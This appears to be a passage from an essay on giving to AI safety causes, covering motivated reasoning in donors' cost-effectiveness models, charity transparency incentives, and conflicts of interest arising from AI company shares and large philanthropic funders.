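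A charity's staff are paid from the money they raise, so listeners expect them to argue for the charity. They can still mislead people with correct arithmetic. On the assumptions behind the $125 figure, a $1,000 gift saves eight lives in expectation. A fundraiser who writes "your gift will save eight lives" will almost certainly be wrong. They could describe the same bet by writing "your gift has about a one-in-a-billion chance of helping to save everyone", but that would probably raise less money.

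Competition makes this temptation stronger. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises two concerns: that charities will all pitch directly to employees of the AI company Anthropic, many of whom have suddenly become rich, and that charities will be disingenuous to raise more. If every charity exaggerates because it may gain by doing so, donors stop believing any of them. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, expects people to be "knocking down their door" once they learn of someone's new wealth. He says his own group has tried to be slow and respectful.

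A grantmaker has less freedom than a private donor because other people gave her the money for a purpose. A donor may spend Yudkowsky's 5 percent on warm feelings, but a grantmaker who spent 5 percent of other people's money on her own warm feelings would be cheating them. When Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, it would have been wrong for her to move its AI budget to animal causes because animals' suffering made her cry. Donors can agree to give a grantmaker more discretion. Someone who gives to a Manifund regrantor has chosen to back that person's taste, so the regrantor may follow it, though she still has to say what she funded and why.

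### A model built after the decision

A donor can use a calculation to justify a choice she has already made, even though a calculation looks like a reason anyone can assess. Dickens was unusually open about having decided to give to AI policy before he built the model that favoured it. He said that if the model had not favoured AI policy, he would have changed the model, and that if he could find no reasonable way to make it fit, he would have changed his mind.

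People often reason this way, though it may sound like cheating. If an accountant's spreadsheet shows that a corner shop made $40 million, she looks for an error, because her general knowledge is better evidence than the spreadsheet. Dickens had followed AI risk for years, so it would have been odd for him to trust made-up inputs over everything else he knew. He also told readers the order in which he had done things, so he wasn't hiding anything.

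A model's result is weaker evidence when the modeller chose the inputs to support a view he already held. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that policy and technical research are equally likely to be the better use of money. If policy is better, a modeller who favours it has perhaps a 95 percent chance of finding reasonable inputs that support it. If research is better, he might still have an 80 percent chance, because reasonable people disagree so widely about the inputs. A result favouring policy should then raise the reader's confidence in policy from 50 percent to only 54 percent. If the modeller had instead fixed his inputs before seeing any results, and the model would pick the better option 80 percent of the time, the same result should raise the reader's confidence to 80 percent.

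So the model's conclusion is weak evidence for anyone except Dickens. The model is more useful for understanding the disagreement. A reader who thinks the world has about an even chance of solving alignment without government action can use it to reach the opposite conclusion, regardless of which answer Dickens wanted.

A donor's willingness to change her mind is a safeguard only if the model could have given an answer she didn't want. With enough uncertain inputs, a determined donor can nearly always find a plausible set that gives the answer she prefers. She can also go wrong without inventing anything, by repeatedly checking the results she dislikes and accepting the others straight away. One remedy is to write down the inputs before seeing the result and let someone who disagrees with her choose a second set.

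### Conclusions that suit the speaker

Gregory Lewis describes a related warning sign in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), which is that the same option turns out to be best by two different standards. In his example, Oliver tells Eleanor that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor says that she mainly cares about human welfare, and Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. Lewis accepts that things that are good in one way are often good in another. Fast runners, for example, tend to throw further than most people. But the best sprinter is seldom the best discus thrower, partly because athletes train for one event at the expense of the other, and partly because many people are nearly as fast and one of them probably throws further.

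A donor is in Oliver's position if she finds that the subject she loves is also where her money does the most good. Suppose she could score a hundred causes for how much they fascinate her and for how much good another dollar would do there. If both scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, her favourite has roughly an 11 percent chance of also doing the most good. That is far better than the 1 percent chance of a random pick, but still unlikely. Lewis notes that the chance is higher if a few options are far better than the rest, which may well be true of charities.

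Eleanor can't infer from Oliver's bias that he is wrong, but she can give his arguments less weight, as she would if a Christian apologist had selected the evidence on whether God exists. She should usually keep talking to him, since she may have misjudged him and he may know things she doesn't. Lewis advises against rushing to accuse people of bias, because the other side can nearly always make the same accusation.

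He suggests looking for beliefs that fail to change when they should. Suppose a donor gives to an AI group because she hopes that wise machines will end death. She is then persuaded that the danger of extinction matters much more, and concludes that the same group is also the best one for reducing that danger. Her new belief should have changed some of her choices, but it only gave her new reasons for the choice she had already made. Another sign is that someone stops reasoning as soon as they reach the conclusion they wanted. For example, a donor may reject direct work on the far future as speculative and instead give to a poverty charity for its long-term effects, without asking whether those effects are any less speculative.

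Oliver could answer that people who know opera well are better placed to see its value. Lewis proposes ways to test this. If people who learned about human welfare before they discovered opera rarely agree with Oliver, his view probably owes more to his having loved opera first than to his knowledge of it. If careful thinkers tend to switch from supporting the opera to supporting malaria nets, that also counts against his view. One could test support for AI risk research in the same way, by comparing people who loved computing first with people who looked for the best way to help and only later learned about AI.

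Lewis applied the warning to animal charities, poverty charities and research on ageing, but he found no good examples among causes that aim to protect the far future. He admitted that his own bias might explain this. He also said he had made suspicious arguments for poverty charities himself, and doubted that he had stayed in medicine for the right reasons. A donor can avoid much of the problem by claiming less. It is much easier to believe that AI risk research is fascinating and does a lot of good than that it is both the most fascinating cause and the one that does the most good.

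### What a charity gains by saying little

Donors' reasons also affect how charities behave. Writing for GiveWell in 2011, Karnofsky argued that if most donors picked the charity with the highest estimated value, charities would have every incentive to announce an ambitious programme and disclose nothing else, because further details could only show that they were achieving less than the programme was supposed to achieve in theory.

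His own method for discounting rough estimates reverses the incentive. On his scale, an average charity scores 0. A secretive group might start with an estimated value of 4 and an error of 4, then open its records, which lower the estimate to 1 and the error to 0.5.

| What the donor sees | Taken literally | After Karnofsky's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| A bold estimate and no records | 4 | 0.24 |
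| Records that show a quarter of the claimed value | 1 | 0.8 |

A donor who takes estimates literally values the group less for being honest. A donor who discounts them values it more than three times as highly as before, but only if the group's records reduce her uncertainty. An AI safety group can publish its budget, failed projects and plans, but not how far it has lowered the chance of a catastrophe, because it doesn't know.

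Karnofsky also feared that such donors would never pay to question their favourite cause. He imagined people who believe that trying to control the weather has a far higher expected value than anything else they could do. They would struggle to justify an expensive study of whether they can control the weather at all, although they need such a study most when they hold that belief.

A more careful calculation would justify the study. Suppose funders are about to spend $1 billion on a line of research that has a 50 percent chance of being worthless, and a $10 million study would reveal whether it is. If they would move the money to bed nets on learning that the research was worthless, the study would save about 91,000 lives in expectation, compared with about 1,800 if the $10 million went to nets instead. Someone with $1,000 at stake should pay at most about $500 for the same information,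 so she has to rely on large funders to commission the study. Those funders may not want to, especially if their staff have spent years on the research.

Jonah S. argued in 2010 that the Singularity Institute was harming its own cause, and in a follow-up on LessWrong he demanded transparency. He agreed that reducing existential risk ultimately matters more than aid to poor countries. But he thought setting money aside until a transparent and accountable organisation existed had a higher expected value than giving to the Institute. He wanted the Institute to publish a page of its past mistakes, as GiveWell did. Without accusing Yudkowsky of deliberate fraud, he argued that people fool themselves more easily than they fool others, so an organisation that has to convince outsiders is less likely to deceive itself.

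He also took a rule from a post by Dario Amodei, then a GiveWell donor, that one should assume the worst about charities that don't open themselves to scrutiny. This is harsher than discounting and can be unfair to a young group with three overworked staff or to one whose findings would be dangerous to publish, but it gives good charities a strong reason to speak up. One of the Institute's monthly donors wrote that a comment in the dispute had done more than anything else to persuade them to stop giving. Another reader blamed Yudkowsky's replies rather than the criticism. Jonah S. later regretted the tone of his post, and said in 2014 that its criticisms no longer applied to the renamed Institute.

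### Friends' salaries and company shares

Cotra felt uneasy about private gifts that would slightly raise her friends' pay. Friendship gives a donor knowledge about a researcher, but it also makes the donor want that researcher to do well. The donor may be able to separate the knowledge from the wish, but a stranger who hears the recommendation can't. The donor can deal with most of the problem by mentioning the friendship or, when the money belongs to someone else, by letting another person decide.

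She has since joined METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. METR refuses any donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. It has also never accepted funding from those companies, although they give it substantial free use of their models.

Such rules matter more now that people with shares in AI companies may become the field's largest donors. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offering price (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). But Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders haven't settled when they will give, how much or to whom, and may have to hold their shares for up to a year. The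 company has also put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and it adds up to three shares for every one that employees pledge to charity.

After giving away 80 percent, the founders would still have $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each, so they keep a personal interest in the share price. The pledged shares also create a conflict of interest, even for someone who wants nothing for herself. If alarming news about Anthropic's models cut the price by 10 percent, the pledges would lose $11.2 billion, six times what Manifund expects all of AI safety to receive in 2026. Charities that hope for some of this money would also lose out, so they too have a reason to prefer good news.

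Karnofsky now faces a version of this problem at Anthropic, where he led the latest revision of the company's policy for managing the risks of its models. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, he has pointed out that many employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

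Nonprofits have handled money from AI companies and their employees in different ways. When Transformer asked in early 2026, Epoch AI, which tracks what AI systems can do, was accepting money from the large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from those companies' employees. Even METR's rule may have a gap, because METR takes money from pooled funds such as Longview's, and an Anthropic employee could give to a pooled fund without directing where the money goes. Transformer, which reported all this, disclosed that it gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving.

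Coefficient's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, invested early in Anthropic. According to KSL, they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. That removes the private gain, but the nonprofit still has more to give away when the shares rise in value. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately depends on this money and therefore has a conflict of interest when it assesses Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the allegation without checking it. Coefficient's chief executive replied that the shares had not gone to Coefficient, and METR's incomplete public list of supporters names neither Coefficient nor the couple's foundation. The accusation may be wrong, but outsiders can't easily test it while the nonprofit that holds the shares remains unnamed.

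One Anthropic employee, commenting under *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, said that owning shares didn't affect their decisions much, and that directing the money to good ends was worth it. This may be true, but it describes the employee's own state of mind, so it gives other people as little to go on as "it fascinates me" does. The employee had thought about irrevocably committing all their shares to charity, mainly because other people would be able to see it. Such a commitment would show that they didn't expect to get rich, but only selling the shares would remove their interest in the share price.

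Some critics expect this money not to go to anything that threatens the industry. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, which critics call motivated reasoning. By Lewis's standard his conclusion is suspicious, because what he considers best for the world also suits his employer, but that doesn't make it false. Anthropic's 2026 gift of $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, is some evidence against the critics, though rules can burden a company's rivals more than the company itself.

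Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would not help, because many of the people who know the most have one. The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar, a severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be very enthusiastic if Anthropic's employees spent their money on improving their own industry. He also thought that groups paid by the industry would find it hard to resist competitive pressure unless something held all the companies to account. A shareholder could act on both points by donating to a fund whose managers own no AI shares and giving them her advice in writing.

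### What the public can ask of a large donor

Even a donor with no conflict of interest may have too much power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that wealth could become so concentrated that a small group effectively controls government policy. He sees philanthropy as one remedy, and thinks those leading the AI boom should give away both their wealth and their power. But a donor who chooses where their billions go keeps much of that power.

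The political theorist Rob Reich objects in *Just Giving* (2018) that large foundations are not accountable to the public. A business that serves people badly loses customers, and a politician who does so can lose an election, but nobody can remove a foundation's donor. The public also helps pay for the donor's gifts. If a deduction saves a donor 35 cents in tax for each dollar given, a $1 billion gift costs the treasury $350 million, and citizens who would have spent that money differently have no say. Reich concludes that large gifts call for scrutiny as well as gratitude.

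Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that a gift can be objectionable even when it does good, because it can put people under the influence of someone they never chose and can't hold to account. An expected-value calculation doesn't answer this objection, because it estimates how much good a gift does, and her concern is who had the right to decide. The question is pressing for AI risk research because work on what AI systems should obey, or on which laws should govern them, affects everyone. A donor who gives $1,000 gains almost no such power, but a funder that supplies over half of a field's money largely decides which ideas researchers pursue.

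Defenders reply that private donors can support what majorities neglect. In 2010 a handful of people paid for the Singularity Institute when hardly anyone in government took its subject seriously. Reich himself similarly argues that foundations can pay for long and risky experiments that companies and elected governments avoid, because foundations answer to neither customers nor voters. Donors who care about future generations can add that the unborn have no vote. But these donors have appointed themselves to speak for people who can never dismiss them, which gives them more reason to let critics examine their work.

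The defence also assumes that there are many donors with different ideas. According to Transformer, Coefficient has conceded that it provides a large share of AI safety funding and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots. If new donors follow Coefficient's advice, the field will have more donors but little more variety in their ideas. AI risk research is also less neglected than it was, and governments have begun to fund some of it. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, helps fund METR.

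A donor who needed the majority's approval could never fund what the majority overlooks. But people can assess a donor's reason without accepting it. A large funder can publish what each grant is for, what would count as failure, who recommended it and which shares those people own. A citizen who thinks the danger from AI is nonsense could then see whether the money did what the funder intended. People can assess an estimate of $125 per life saved only if the funder also publishes the guesses behind it, since otherwise the estimate is no easier to check than a donor's fascination with the subject.

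Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund doesn't meet the standard yet. When the company announced the fund in October 2026, it ruled out lobbying and political gifts but said little else about which causes or organisations the fund would support. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said it was hard to discuss "because it's all so abstract" (Boston 25 News, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). The company has promised to give details in the coming months of how it will govern the fund.
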